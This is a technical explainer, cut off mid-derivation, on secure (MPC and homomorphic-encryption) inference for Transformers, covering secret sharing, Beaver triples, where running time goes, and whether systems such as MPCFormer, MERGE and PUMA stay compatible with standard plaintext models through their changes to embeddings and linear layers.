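# Transformer architecture changes for faster secure inference, and why they do not fit standard plaintext models

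## What is secure inference, and when is a changed Transformer incompatible?

Secure inference runs a machine-learning model on someone's data without showing the data to the model's owner or the model to the data's owner. For example, a hospital could put a patient's notes through a company's language model and read the answer, while the company learns nothing about the patient and the hospital learns nothing about the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Ordinary serving, called plaintext deployment, can protect only the data or the model, because the prompt, the weights and every intermediate value are exposed on the machine that runs the model. That machine usually belongs to the provider, who keeps the weights secret but can read the prompt. If the hospital ran the model on its own machine, the notes would stay private, but the company would have to hand over the weights.

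Most language models today are Transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Cryptographers can run them securely, but not yet quickly. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security mechanisms for hosted models, reports that cryptographic inference remains orders of magnitude slower than plaintext inference, and that most evaluations stop at models the size of BERT, a text-reading model that Google published in 2018. Das, Azad and Saxena audited 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) and found none above 13 billion parameters under conventional protection, while production models have hundreds of billions or more.

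Several research groups have therefore changed the Transformer itself, replacing parts that cryptography handles badly with parts it handles well. The changed network runs faster, but it may fail to load published weights, give different answers from the original, or need its own software. Researchers accept these drawbacks because of how the cryptography works and which steps take the most time.

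### Who holds what, and what the promise covers

The user holds the input and the provider holds the weights. One or more servers run the protocol, and these may belong to the user and provider or to somebody else. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference*, classify systems by who runs the servers. In a two-party system, only the user and the provider take part. Some systems add a trusted dealer, who gives both sides random numbers and takes no further part. Others spread the work over three servers. Helpers make matrix arithmetic much more efficient, but everyone must assume that the helpers will not collude with anybody, which some researchers consider unrealistic.

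Most systems guarantee security only against a semi-honest adversary, a party that follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. Formally, a protocol is secure in this sense if, for each party, an algorithm given only that party's input and output can fabricate a convincing record of what the party saw during the run. The real record then reveals nothing about the other party's secret beyond what the input and output already reveal.

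Secure inference does not remove every risk. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol, and defending against that adds considerable overhead. A user may also learn something about the model from its answers, which encryption during inference cannot prevent. Das and colleagues add that the input length, the number of tokens and the volume of traffic can leak even when everything else is hidden, and that papers treat such leaks inconsistently.

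The formal definition also requires correctness, which means the protocol must return the true output of whichever model the provider puts into it. A protocol that runs an altered Transformer without error is correct in this sense even if the original would have given a different output, so a proof of correctness does not show whether the two models are compatible.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

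Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function together without showing each other their inputs. For Transformers, it usually relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it. *MPCFORMER* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with small numbers. The user has x = 1, keeps −3 and sends 4 to the provider. The provider has y = 2, keeps −48 and sends 50 to the user. To add x and y, each side adds the two shares it holds. The user gets 47 and the provider gets −44, which sum to 3. The two sides exchange no messages during the addition. Real systems do this with integers that wrap around at a large power of two, typically 2⁶⁴, so that a single share looks uniformly random.

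Multiplication is harder because the product contains cross terms, such as −3 × −48, that neither side can compute alone. The standard remedy is a Beaver triple, named after Donald Beaver's 1991 paper. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all of which the two sides hold only as shares. Suppose a = 5, b = −3 and c = −15. The user's shares are then 2, 4 and −20, and the provider's are 3, −7 and 5.

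1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The user gets −5 and 46, the provider 1 and −41.
2. They exchange these results and add them up. Both now know ε = x − a = −4 and δ = y − b = 5. Since neither knows a or b, the two differences give away nothing about x or y.
3. The user computes −20 + ε·4 + δ·2 + εδ = −46. The provider computes 5 + ε·(−7) + δ·3 = 48.
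4. The two results are shares of the product: −46 + 48 = 2, which is 1 × 2.

The method works because xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = c + εb + δa + εδ. It takes one round of communication and uses up the triple. The parties can prepare triples in an offline phase before any query arrives, and published latencies sometimes leave that phase out.

In CrypTen, the open-source MPC library from Facebook's research group on which Li, Shao and colleagues built MPCFormer, an addition needs no rounds of communication, a multiplication needs one, and a comparison such as "is x below zero?" needs seven. For a comparison, the parties first convert their shares of a 64-bit number into shares of its individual bits, which takes six rounds, and then convert the answer back, which takes one more.

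*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids triples by using three servers. It splits each number into three parts and gives each server two of them. One server's parts reveal nothing about the number, but any two servers could combine theirs to reconstruct it. To multiply, each server combines its parts locally, masks the result and sends it to a neighbour in one message.

Homomorphic encryption (HE) avoids repeated communication during the computation. The user encrypts the input, the provider computes on the ciphertext using its own unencrypted weights, and the user decrypts the answer. The drawback is that HE supports very few operations. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), a paper on running the language model Llama 3 under HE, explains that a Transformer has to become a sequence of additions, multiplications and rotations (shifts of the many numbers packed into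 one ciphertext). Comparisons, divisions and exponentials are not available, so the provider has to replace them with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range.

Depth, the number of multiplications in a row, is also limited. Every operation adds noise to the ciphertext, and with too much noise the user can no longer decrypt it. Some schemes fix the maximum depth in advance. To go further, the provider must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which carries out decryption under a layer of encryption and leaves a ciphertext with less noise. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) cites several earlier measurements in which bootstrapping takes up most of the running time. The length of the longest chain of multiplications therefore has a large effect on speed. Computing x⁸ takes three squarings in a row, and a decent polynomial approximation of a reciprocal or square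 root may need many more steps.

### A Transformer in the order data passes

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an id number. The user's device can do that conversion itself.

The embedding step turns each token id into a vector by reading one row of the embedding table. In plaintext this is a memory lookup and takes almost no time. In secure inference the id must stay hidden from the server, so the server can't look up the row directly. Instead, a secure system multiplies the whole table by a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has a table of about 30,000 rows and 768 columns, so this takes more than 20 million multiplications for each token, nearly all of them by zero. In some systems the user's device builds the one-hot vector, so the model takes that vector as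 input instead of an id.

An attention layer uses three weight matrices to turn the token vectors into queries Q, keys K and values V. It then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of a query vector. The product QKᵀ scores every token against every other. Softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and those weights mix the values. Multiplying by a weight matrix is comparatively fast under both kinds of cryptography, but QKᵀ and the product with V are slower because both factors depend on the hidden input. Softmax is the slowest part. For a score xᵢ it computes exp(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − m), where m is the largest score in the row. Finding m requires comparisons, the exponential requires a chain of squarings, and the division requires an iterative approximation.

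The feed-forward block then applies two weight matrices with an activation function between them. In BERT and GPT-2, this function is GELU, defined as (x/2)·(1 + erf(x/√2)), a smooth curve that stays near 0 for very negative inputs and near x for large positive ones. No finite sequence of additions and multiplications computes the error function erf exactly. CrypTen approximates it with a long Taylor series, and each power in the series requires more multiplications.

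BERT applies LayerNorm after attention and again after the feed-forward block. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector, divides by the standard deviation, and rescales the result with trained constants. The mean and standard deviation depend on the input, so the servers must compute an inverse square root on values hidden from them.

BERT-base repeats these blocks twelve times, and a final linear layer produces the scores for its task. A generative model such as GPT-2 produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The slow operations therefore run again for each token generated.

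MPC and HE have different bottlenecks. In Das and colleagues' comparison, GELU requires the most communication under MPC, but a shallow polynomial is enough to approximate it under HE. LayerNorm's inverse square root uses the most depth under HE. A model change that helps a lot with one method may therefore help little with the other.

### Where 59 seconds go

Li, Shao and colleagues timed BERT-base on a 512-token input. The run took less than a second without cryptography and 59.0 seconds with CrypTen, divided as follows.

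| Function | Data sent | Communication | Computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.3 GB | 34.1 s | 5.9 s | 40.0 s |
| GELU | 14.8 GB | 9.6 s | 1.4 s | 11.0 s |
| Matrix products | 3.5 GB | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 7.5 s |
| Everything else | not listed | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| All functions | not listed | 46.5 s | 12.5 s | 59.0 s |

Matrix products are most of the work in plaintext, but they take only 13% of the time in this secure setup, while softmax and GELU take 86%. Communication takes 79% of the total time, so counting arithmetic operations, the usual way to predict a Transformer's speed, predicts speed poorly here.

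The imbalance follows from the Beaver triple. To multiply two matrices, the parties exchange one masked copy of each and do the rest locally, so traffic grows with the size of the matrices rather than the much larger number of multiplications needed to compute their product. Softmax and GELU require more communication because each element needs its own chain of multiplications, and each multiplication in the chain requires another exchange. BERT-base has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers, and each head scores 512 × 512 pairs of tokens, so one input requires about 38 million exponentials.

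Besides sending large volumes of data, the parties must wait for each round of messages. To find the largest of 512 scores, they compare the scores in pairs, then compare the winners, through nine levels. At seven rounds per comparison, this takes at least 63 rounds in every layer. Li, Shao and colleagues placed their two machines close together on a 10-gigabit link, where a round is quick. Huang and colleagues consider a wide-area network with a 70-millisecond round trip more realistic, reasoning that parties who must not collude will seldom share a building. On such a network, those 63 rounds alone would take over two seconds per layer, even if both parties sent their messages at the same time.

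This profile is the best-known argument for changing softmax and GELU, but it covers only one model, input length and set-up. Shortening the input to 128 tokens cuts the number of exponentials sixteenfold but the number of GELU evaluations only fourfold. The half second for "everything else" also looks too low. It has to include normalisation, and Dong and colleagues report that MPCFormer simulated the overhead of LayerNorm with BatchNorm, which takes less computation because its means and variances are fixed after training.

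The split between linear and non-linear work varies by system. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Iron, a two-party system that uses HE for its matrix products and has no dealer. Iron's non-linear functions took about 60% of more than 280 seconds, which leaves a much larger share for the linear work.

Text generation divides the running time differently again. *MERGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2 took 1,328 seconds under CrypTen, including 455 for softmax, 321 for the embedding step and 252 for linear layers. Communication took only 114 of the 455 seconds for softmax, so it does not dominate on every set-up. The two profiles largely explain why MPCFormer replaces softmax and GELU, while MERGE, a system for generating text, also targets the embedding step and the linear layers.

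### Four tests of compatibility

A provider who already serves a model in plaintext has a checkpoint (the file of trained weights), software that loads it, and applications that depend on the model's answers. A secure system is compatible with all three if it passes four tests.

- It loads the same checkpoint, without retraining. A script that merely converts the file to another format does no harm.
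- It keeps the same inputs and outputs. Token ids go in and the usual scores or tokens come out, so that programs on either side need no change.
- It gives the same results within a stated error. Exact equality is out of reach, because secure systems store numbers with limited precision (PUMA keeps 18 binary places after the point) and approximate some functions. It matters how the designers measure the error, since two models can reach the same benchmark score while disagreeing on individual inputs.
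- It runs the same model code, for instance a definition from the public library of Hugging Face, the main host of open models. Otherwise engineers must write a second version and keep it in step with the first.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A hand-written BERT that loads Google's weights and reproduces the original model's answers fails only the code test, which inconveniences engineers but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

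Compatibility usually depends on whether a change is an exact rewrite or alters the function that the model computes. For example, two weight matrices with no operation between them can be merged into one, because W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x for every x. This changes the stored weights but not the outputs. Similarly, Dong and colleagues replace the many divisions by the same sum in softmax with one reciprocal and many multiplications. Subtracting the maximum m from every score is also exact, since the factor exp(−m) cancels between numerator and denominator.

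Any other constant would cancel just as well. Computing an exact maximum under HE takes so much bootstrapping that NEXUS, an HE system, subtracts a fixed number instead. The result is the same in exact arithmetic, but in limited precision the scores can drift out of the range where the polynomials are accurate. Huang and colleagues cite an accuracy loss of 0.20 to 0.40% on BERT-base, so even an exact rewrite still needs the test on results.

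Other changes alter the function the model computes. MPCFormer replaces the exponential in softmax with a quadratic, (x + c)², and Li, Shao and colleagues say that the values "differ a lot". Because the weights were fitted to the exponential, no script can convert the checkpoint, and the provider has to train them again. MERGE merges linear layers, but only after replacing the softmax and simplifying the LayerNorm between them, so the merged layers are not an exact rewrite of the original.

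Close approximations fall in between. Dong and colleagues replace GELU with a few short polynomials whose average error is below 0.00168. The replacement is technically a different function, but the original weights still work with it, and the error is small and can be stated and checked.

### The charge of incompatibility

The objection that such changes hinder deployment comes from PUMA. In September 2023 Dong and colleagues listed "incompatible architectures" among the faults of earlier systems, along with inefficiency and the need for retraining. They named MPCFormer and MERGE, and argued that splitting the embedding procedure and reorganising linear layers conflict with existing plaintext systems and "would lead to deployment obstacles". The 2025 journal version repeats the objection and adds that providers would have to redo the manual work for each new model, while new models come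 out every week.

Li, Shao and colleagues call MPCFormer an "easy-to-adopt" framework. Liang and colleagues use the same phrase for MERGE and call it compatible with GPT-2, T5 and Bart, three widely used text generators. Neither paper describes its framework as incompatible with standard plaintext models.

Dong and colleagues have an interest in this criticism because their own system, PUMA, competes with both of the others. The 2023 paper's ten authors all worked at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. PUMA's main selling point is that it runs published models unchanged. Dong and colleagues claim it is about twice as fast as MPCFormer, but their comparison switched off MPCFormer's fast quadratic substitutes, a choice they justify by pointing out that PUMA needs no retraining. Comparisons in this field are difficult in any case. Das and colleagues judged only one of the 1,891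 possible pairs among their 62 systems to be directly comparable.

Still, the rivals' own papers support the factual part of the charge. MPCFormer takes a trained Transformer, a dataset and a set of substitute functions, and returns a second Transformer trained to imitate the first. MERGE exports a modified model after two steps of retraining. Both fail the checkpoint test by design, because they use the original weights only as a starting point.

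Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "compatible" means. Liang and colleagues use it to mean that the recipe can start from many existing models, while Dong and colleagues use it to mean that the secure system runs the provider's existing model unchanged. MERGE can be compatible in the first sense but not the second. Dong and colleagues' claim that the changes are "obstacles" to deployment is less well supported, because they measured speed and accuracy but not the engineering hours needed to convert a model or the price of retraining one.

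## How have embeddings been changed, and what does that break?

Dong and colleagues criticize two systems, MPCFormer and MERGE, for incompatible architectures, and both systems change the embedding step. MPCFormer moves part of it to the user's device, and MERGE skips it for every token the model generates. Neither change would be worth making in plaintext, where an embedding takes one memory access.

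### Why a secret index is expensive

A server that holds only an encrypted or secret-shared token id can't use it as a memory address to look up the embedding. Any memory access that varied with the token would also reveal the token, so the server has to do the same work on every row of the embedding table.

Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table selects one row. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, whose rows in the table are (2, 1), (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (4, 4). The one-hot vector for the third token is (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the table gives 0·(2, 1) + 0·(5, 0) + 1·(−1, 3) + 0·(4, 4) = (−1, 3), which is the third row. If the vector is hidden, the server does the same arithmetic for every token and does not learn which row was selected.

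*HE-LRM* (2025), a paper on encrypted recommendation models, splits embedding lookup into building the hidden one-hot vector and multiplying it by the table. Cryptography handles the matrix multiplication fairly well. Building the vector is harder, and systems differ mainly in who does it.

Private information retrieval, an older technique, lets a user fetch a database record without revealing which one. It does not fit embedding lookup because retrieval protocols usually return the record to the user, whereas the next layer of the model needs the embedding on the server, still encrypted (Cheon, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*).

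*Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) notes that most private Transformer implementations assume the embedding has already happened, although the embedding table is part of the model. Their published running times may therefore omit a necessary step.

### Moving the work to the user's device

The user knows the token, so the user's device can build the one-hot vector with almost no computation. MPCFormer and CrypTen, the library it is built on, both rely on this. The device secret-shares the vector, and the parties multiply it by the secret-shared embedding table.

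An engineer who adapts a published model this way must change both the model and the user's program. In the model, a matrix product with the same embedding table replaces the layer that accepts token ids. The user's program still splits the text into tokens, but it must then create a matrix with one row per token and one column per vocabulary entry, convert it to the protocol's number format and share it. Position embeddings don't need this change, because the positions are public once the length is public.

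Dong and colleagues say that the engineer has to "carefully strip off the one-hot step from the pre-trained models". The wording is a little loose, since ordinary software usually reads the row by its address and builds no one-hot vector. The actual change is to the type of input the model accepts.

The new input is much larger. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so a 128-token text becomes a matrix of 128 × 30,522, or about 3.9 million numbers. At 64 bits per number, one share of that matrix takes up about 31 MB, compared with about 1 KB for one share of the 128 token ids.

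The 31 MB matters most when the user only uploads shares to outside servers. It could then be most of the user's traffic, and it would take more than 12 seconds to send on a 20-megabit-per-second uplink. A user who is one of the computing parties already exchanges gigabytes for the rest of the model, so the 31 MB adds little.

In *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), the owner of an input does not need to send shares of it at the start. The parties generate pseudorandom numbers that sum to zero, and the owner adds the input to its own number. The parties exchange the matrix later, in masked form, when they multiply it by the embedding table.

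This is a mild change by the four tests of compatibility. The original table still works, no layer needs retraining, and the product returns the same row. Only the input format and some code differ, and a small client library could hide both from the application. MPCFormer does retrain its embeddings, but for a different reason. Li, Shao and colleagues use distillation to repair the model after replacing softmax and GELU, and that distillation also covers the embedding layer.

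If the user's device builds the vector, a dishonest user could send (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and receive the model's answer to a blend of two tokens, which no text can produce. The security proofs do not cover this because they assume semi-honest users, who would not do it. A provider worried about people probing the model would want to check for such inputs.

Some HE systems put the whole embedding table on the user's device, which looks up the row and sends the encrypted embedding. The server then doesn't have to do the lookup, but the user receives part of the model. In GPT-2 small, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, which make up 38.6 million of the model's 124 million weights. If the model is already public, this reveals nothing secret, but the device must still store and update the table. In tests by Cheon and colleagues, the largest table from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors,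 took up about 2.3 GB.

### Feeding the hidden state back in

A text generator needs embeddings for its own output as well as for the prompt. In ordinary generation, the last layer's output, called the hidden state, yields the scores from which the system picks a token, and the embedding table turns that token into the next input vector. MERGE cuts this loop short. It takes the hidden state itself as the next input vector, a method that Liang and colleagues call embedding resending:

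Eₜ = [Eₜ₋₁ ; hₜ₋₁]

Here Eₜ is the list of input vectors at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the final hidden state at the last position of the previous step, and the semicolon means "append". Only the prompt, E₀, passes through the embedding table. The model still computes scores and picks tokens to produce the user's text, but the next step can start without them.

An ordinary GPT-2 can't work this way because it wasn't trained to make its hidden states resemble the embeddings of the tokens they predict. Liang and colleagues add two kinds of training. The first uses an alignment loss, the average of 1 − cos(hₜ₋₁, eₜ) over the training text, where hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state and eₜ is the true embedding of the next token. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. They chose cosine over squared error because attention uses inner products. But cosine doesn't depend on length, so this loss doesn't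 train the hidden state to match the length of the embedding it replaces.

The second kind prepares the model for the errors that remain. During training, each number e in an embedding becomes m·(e + n), where n is drawn uniformly from an interval around zero, and m is 0 with a fixed probability and 1 otherwise. The model has to predict the right token from these damaged inputs. Liang and colleagues found that without such training, the text turned to nonsense once the mean squared error in the embeddings passed roughly 0.05 to 0.08. The total loss is a weighted sum of the alignment loss and the usual prediction loss.

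### What happens to sampling

Liang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the servers can pick tokens in parallel with the rest of the computation. But the equation also means that the tokens already chosen do not affect later ones. The prompt determines the first hidden state, the prompt and that state determine the second, and so on, so the prompt alone fixes the entire sequence of hidden states. With resending, the model therefore draws each token from p(xₜ | prompt), whereas an ordinary model draws it from p(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

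Resending the hidden state may do little harm if the system always takes the highest-scoring token, since the state can learn to stand in for that token. But random sampling can produce mismatched words. Suppose the prompt is "We flew to", and the model gives "New" and "San" a probability of one half each, then "York" and "Francisco" one half each at the next position. An ordinary model that draws "New" can follow it with "York". With resending, the two draws are independent, so half of the outputs are "New Francisco" or "San York".

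The alignment loss makes the problem worse when several continuations are plausible. If two different tokens follow the same words equally often in the training text, the hidden state with the lowest expected loss points halfway between their directions. The next step then starts from a vector that matches neither token.

Other common controls also stop working properly. Beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and extends the best, can only return the same text as greedy picking, because the best sequence is the best token at each position. A provider can still ban a word or force a bracket that a data format requires, but the rest of the text will not adapt. Liang and colleagues tested quality by comparing outputs with reference texts, which does not measure these effects.

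### What resending saves and costs

On GPT-2 with a sequence length of 128, resending alone cuts embedding time from 321 seconds to 5.4 and embedding traffic from 71.4 GB to 1.15 GB. Total time falls from 1,328 seconds to 834, but the lookup accounts for only about 316 of the 494 seconds saved. Much of the rest probably comes from token picking, which Liang and colleagues identify as another slow part of generation. The full MERGE system, which combines resending with merged layers, takes 171 seconds.

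A provider might get much of the traffic saving without changing the model. At 64 bits per number, GPT-2's table takes up about 309 MB, and a Beaver multiplication sends a masked copy in each direction. The 71.4 GB equals about 116 such exchanges, close to one for every token in the sequence. This suggests that the parties masked and sent the same table again at each step. Because the table never changes, they could safely mask it once and reuse that copy, as long as each new one-hot vector gets a fresh mask.

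The next table shows how resending affects the text. BERTScore uses a BERT model to compare the meaning of an output with that of a reference text. chrF++ counts the words and strings of letters the two share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Measure | Original GPT-2 | Resending, not retrained | Resending, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWoz | BERTScore | 0.924 | 0.686 | 0.916 |
| MultiWoz | chrF++ | 43.3 | 4.0 | 44.2 |
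| CommonGen | BERTScore | 0.934 | 0.600 | 0.895 |
| CommonGen | chrF++ | 27.7 | 0.9 | 20.9 |
| DailyDialog | BERTScore | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.821 |
| DailyDialog | chrF++ | 11.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

The published weights are unusable in this loop without retraining. The output has a chrF++ of 4, so it shares almost no text with the reference, although its BERTScore of 0.686 may look tolerable.

Retraining restores performance on MultiWoz, a set of dialogues with a booking assistant, where the retrained model beats the original on four of the six measures that Liang and colleagues report. On CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence containing given words, it does worse than the original on all six. NIST, a measure that gives extra credit for rare phrases, falls from 3.78 to 1.68. Results are mixed on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and chrF++ is slightly lower than without retraining.

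The pattern is consistent with how resending works, but three datasets are too few to prove it. A booking assistant's replies are formulaic, so the next token is often nearly certain and a hidden state can approximate that token's embedding. CommonGen requires particular words but leaves the rest of the sentence open, so an imprecise input vector is more likely to hurt the output.

Resending also requires a different generation loop. Ordinary serving software passes the chosen token's id back to the model, but MERGE passes back a vector. A provider would have to maintain a second set of weights and a second loop, and explain to customers why the two versions produce different text.

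### Letting the servers build the vector

PUMA leaves the model's interface alone. The user's device shares only the token id, and the three servers build the one-hot vector themselves. Dong and colleagues use two steps:

1. For every position i in the vocabulary, the servers run a secret equality test between i and the shared id. Each test yields a shared bit, which is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. No server can read the bits.
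2. The servers multiply the shared bits by the shared table, and the result is a sharing of the right row.

The second step takes less work than ordinary multiplication of two fractional numbers. In PUMA's number format, an ordinary product has too many binary places, and the servers must run another protocol to remove the extra ones. In this step, one factor is always exactly 0 or 1, so the product has no extra places and the servers don't need that protocol.

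For embeddings, the protocol passes all four tests. It takes token ids, uses the original table, returns the original row and follows the model's normal workflow. It needs one equality test per vocabulary entry for each token, or about 3.2 million for a 64-token GPT-2 prompt.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect by generating one token with GPT-2 from prompts of different lengths. They ran MPCFormer without its quadratic functions, so both systems approximated the original softmax and GELU.

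| Prompt length | PUMA traffic | MPCFormer traffic | PUMA time | MPCFormer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 1.9 GB | 4.0 GB | 11.1 s | 29.7 s |
| 32 tokens | 3.8 GB | 5.0 GB | 15.5 s | 34.9 s |
| 64 tokens | 7.8 GB | 7.3 GB | 24.9 s | 43.3 s |

PUMA sends less than half as much data as MPCFormer at 16 tokens but 7% more at 64. Between 32 and 64 tokens, each token adds about 126 MB to PUMA's traffic and 72 MB to MPCFormer's. PUMA stays faster throughout, but its speed advantage shrinks from 2.7 times to 1.7 times. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of building one-hot vectors, but the comparison does not isolate that work from other differences between the systems. On BERT, whose vocabulary is 40% smaller, PUMA still sends 13% less data than MPCFormer at 256 tokens.

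Compatibility therefore adds measurable overhead here, which grows with the vocabulary and the length of the text. To reduce it, a provider could let the user's device build the vectors and keep everything else in PUMA as it is.

### Newer ways to look up a secret row

Since 2025, researchers have found ways to avoid some of this work. With three servers, one option is to rotate the table secretly. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) describes the method for tables in general. One server holds the table, shifts it by a random number of places Δ, and gives the other two servers shares of both the shifted table and Δ. Those two also hold shares of the index x, so they can compute x − Δ, reveal the result to each other and read that position in their shares of the shifted table. For example, if a table has entries 0 to 3 and Δ = 3, the shifted order is 3, 0, 1, 2.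 For x = 2, the servers reveal 2 − 3, which wraps around to 3, and position 3 of the shifted table holds entry 2. The revealed number is random, so the two servers learn nothing about x from it.

This needs no equality tests and would leave the model unchanged, but it suits small tables better than embeddings. Each lookup needs a new shift, because reusing Δ would reveal whether two tokens were equal. BERT's table, padded to a power of two, is about 200 MB at 64 bits per number, so 128 tokens would require about 26 GB for each set of shares. The first server could send the shares before the user's query arrives, and using fewer bits per number would make them smaller.

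Equality tests are even less attractive under HE because each one requires a long chain of multiplications. Cheon and colleagues avoid them by replacing the one-hot vector with another vector that is easier to compute. For example, if two tokens have the one-number embeddings 3 and 7, the user encrypts x = 1 for the first token or x = −1 for the second. The server then computes 5 − 2x, which equals 3 or 7, so neither side needs to build a one-hot vector.

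Let M be the embedding table, with one column per token, and let eⱼ be the one-hot vector for token j. The server needs to compute M·eⱼ, the embedding of token j. If some other vectors vⱼ are linearly independent, there is a fixed matrix L such that L·vⱼ = eⱼ for every token, and so M·eⱼ = (M·L)·vⱼ. The server knows M and L, so it can compute M·L in advance. Cheon and colleagues build each vⱼ from successive powers of a single encrypted complex number. They choose the number for each token so that L is orthogonal, which prevents L from magnifying the small errors of encrypted arithmetic. For a table of p tokens, the number of operations needed to build the vector falls from order p·log p to order p.

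For GPT-2's embedding table, the whole lookup takes 24 milliseconds per token, compared with 445 milliseconds for a 2024 method by Kim and colleagues that builds one-hot vectors on the server. The faster lookup also uses 10 multiplications in a row instead of 29, so the server can do more computation before it has to bootstrap.

These figures are averages over 65,536 tokens processed together, and a full batch takes about 26 minutes on the single processor thread that Cheon and colleagues used. One user with a short prompt would not get the same rate.

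The other condition, which affects compatibility, is that both methods ran on a compressed table. This table approximates each embedding as the sum of four rows, one from each of four small tables of 1,024 rows. The user's device must translate each token into four indices, and the model no longer receives the original embeddings. Cheon and colleagues did not test GPT-2's text with the compressed table. With the larger GloVe table, the accuracy of a film-review classifier fell from 88.6% to 84.5%.

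The algebra does not require compression. GPT-2's full table, padded to 65,536 rows, is 16 times as large as the four small tables combined. If lookup time kept growing in proportion to table size, a lookup would take about 0.4 seconds per token, provided the server had enough memory and numerical precision.

To generate text under HE, the server must feed back a token that it can't decrypt, a problem MERGE avoids. According to *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), earlier systems have the user decrypt the scores at each step, pick a token and return its encrypted embedding. The paper's own system, AR-HE, keeps the whole loop on the server. Its encrypted selection step produces a one-hot vector directly, so there is no token id to convert. The server multiplies that vector by the embedding table and writes the result into the encrypted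 input for the next step, so the chosen token influences what follows, unlike in MERGE.

An encrypted one-hot vector is never exact. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) explains that noise makes the lookup return a mixture of rows for unrelated words. It proposes reordering the table so that similar words sit next to each other, which makes the mixture less harmful. The reordered model is mathematically equivalent to the original as long as every part of the system uses the new numbering, so it needs no retraining.

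Private feedback takes up little of the server's time. Kanpak and Unat found that letting the user select each token instead would save the server only 2.2% of its time per token, and would keep the user online for 4.7 hours to generate 16 tokens with GPT-2 small. Even with all its optimisations, AR-HE takes more than an hour to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per generated token on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. It always picks the highest-scoring token, so it does not offer random sampling. The runs used random weights, which are enough to measure speed and numerical error but not the quality of text from a published checkpoint.

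## How have linear layers been merged or restructured?

Dong and colleagues also object to the way MERGE reorganises a Transformer's linear layers. If a provider multiplies several weight matrices into one before any query arrives, the servers compute fewer secure matrix products and exchange fewer masked matrices. But a standard Transformer has other operations between most of its matrices, so MERGE removes or simplifies those operations to merge the matrices on either side. Two later systems use different methods. PCFormer lets part of the data bypass the operations, and PrivCirNet keeps the layers separate but forces their weights into a repeating pattern.

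### Merges that leave the outputs unchanged

An exact merge of two matrices with nothing between them can include their biases: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). A fixed scale and shift can disappear into the next matrix too. Suppose a layer computes 3x₁ + 5x₂, and the step before it doubles x₁ and adds 1, and multiplies x₂ by 10. Together they compute 3(2x₁ + 1) + 5(10x₂) = 6x₁ + 50x₂ + 3, which is again one row of weights and a bias. In general, if Γ is a diagonal matrix of scales and β is a vector of shifts, then

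W(Γx + β) + b = (WΓ)x + (Wβ + b).

At inference, BatchNorm is a fixed scale and shift, so it folds completely into an adjacent linear layer. LayerNorm folds only in part. Its trained scale and shift can be folded, as can the mean subtraction, which is linear, but the servers must still divide by the standard deviation. They need the input vector to compute the standard deviation, so they can't skip the step that produces that vector.

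Softmax is an obstacle to merging layers because the attention weights it produces depend on the input, so they can't be multiplied into other matrices in advance. GELU prevents the two feed-forward matrices from being merged because it scales each number by a factor that depends on that number, which no single matrix can reproduce.

Some exact merges are still possible, but they can make the model larger. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so each head's query and key matrices could be merged into one. In GPT-2 base, the two matrices are 64 × 768 each and have about 98,000 numbers in total, while their product is a 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000.

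*Primer* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2023), a two-party system, computes the first layer's attention scores directly from the one-hot input. It merges the embedding, query and key matrices exactly inside the protocol, which replaces four interactions with one. For BERT-base with 30 tokens, this reduces the time after the query arrives from 39.0 to 35.4 seconds. Accuracy stays at 84.6% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The merge relies on leaving out the LayerNorm that Google's BERT applies to its embeddings.

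### How MERGE makes a layer mergeable

Liang and colleagues call their replacement for a Transformer layer the merge module. They build it in three steps.

1. They run the original model over the training set, average each head's attention matrix, and use the average as the starting value of a constant matrix. The softmax, the query matrix and the key matrix are then unnecessary.
2. They reduce the LayerNorm between attention and the feed-forward block to its trained scale and shift, an idea from an earlier system called THE-X.
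3. They multiply the value matrix, the attention output matrix, the scale and the first feed-forward matrix into one.

To see how the third step works, let hⱼ be the vector for token j as it enters the layer, and let cᵢⱼ be the constant weight that token i gives to token j. The mixture for token i is mᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼhⱼ. Let W₁ be the value matrix, W₂ the attention output matrix and W₃ the first feed-forward matrix. With a single attention head, the simplified layer computes

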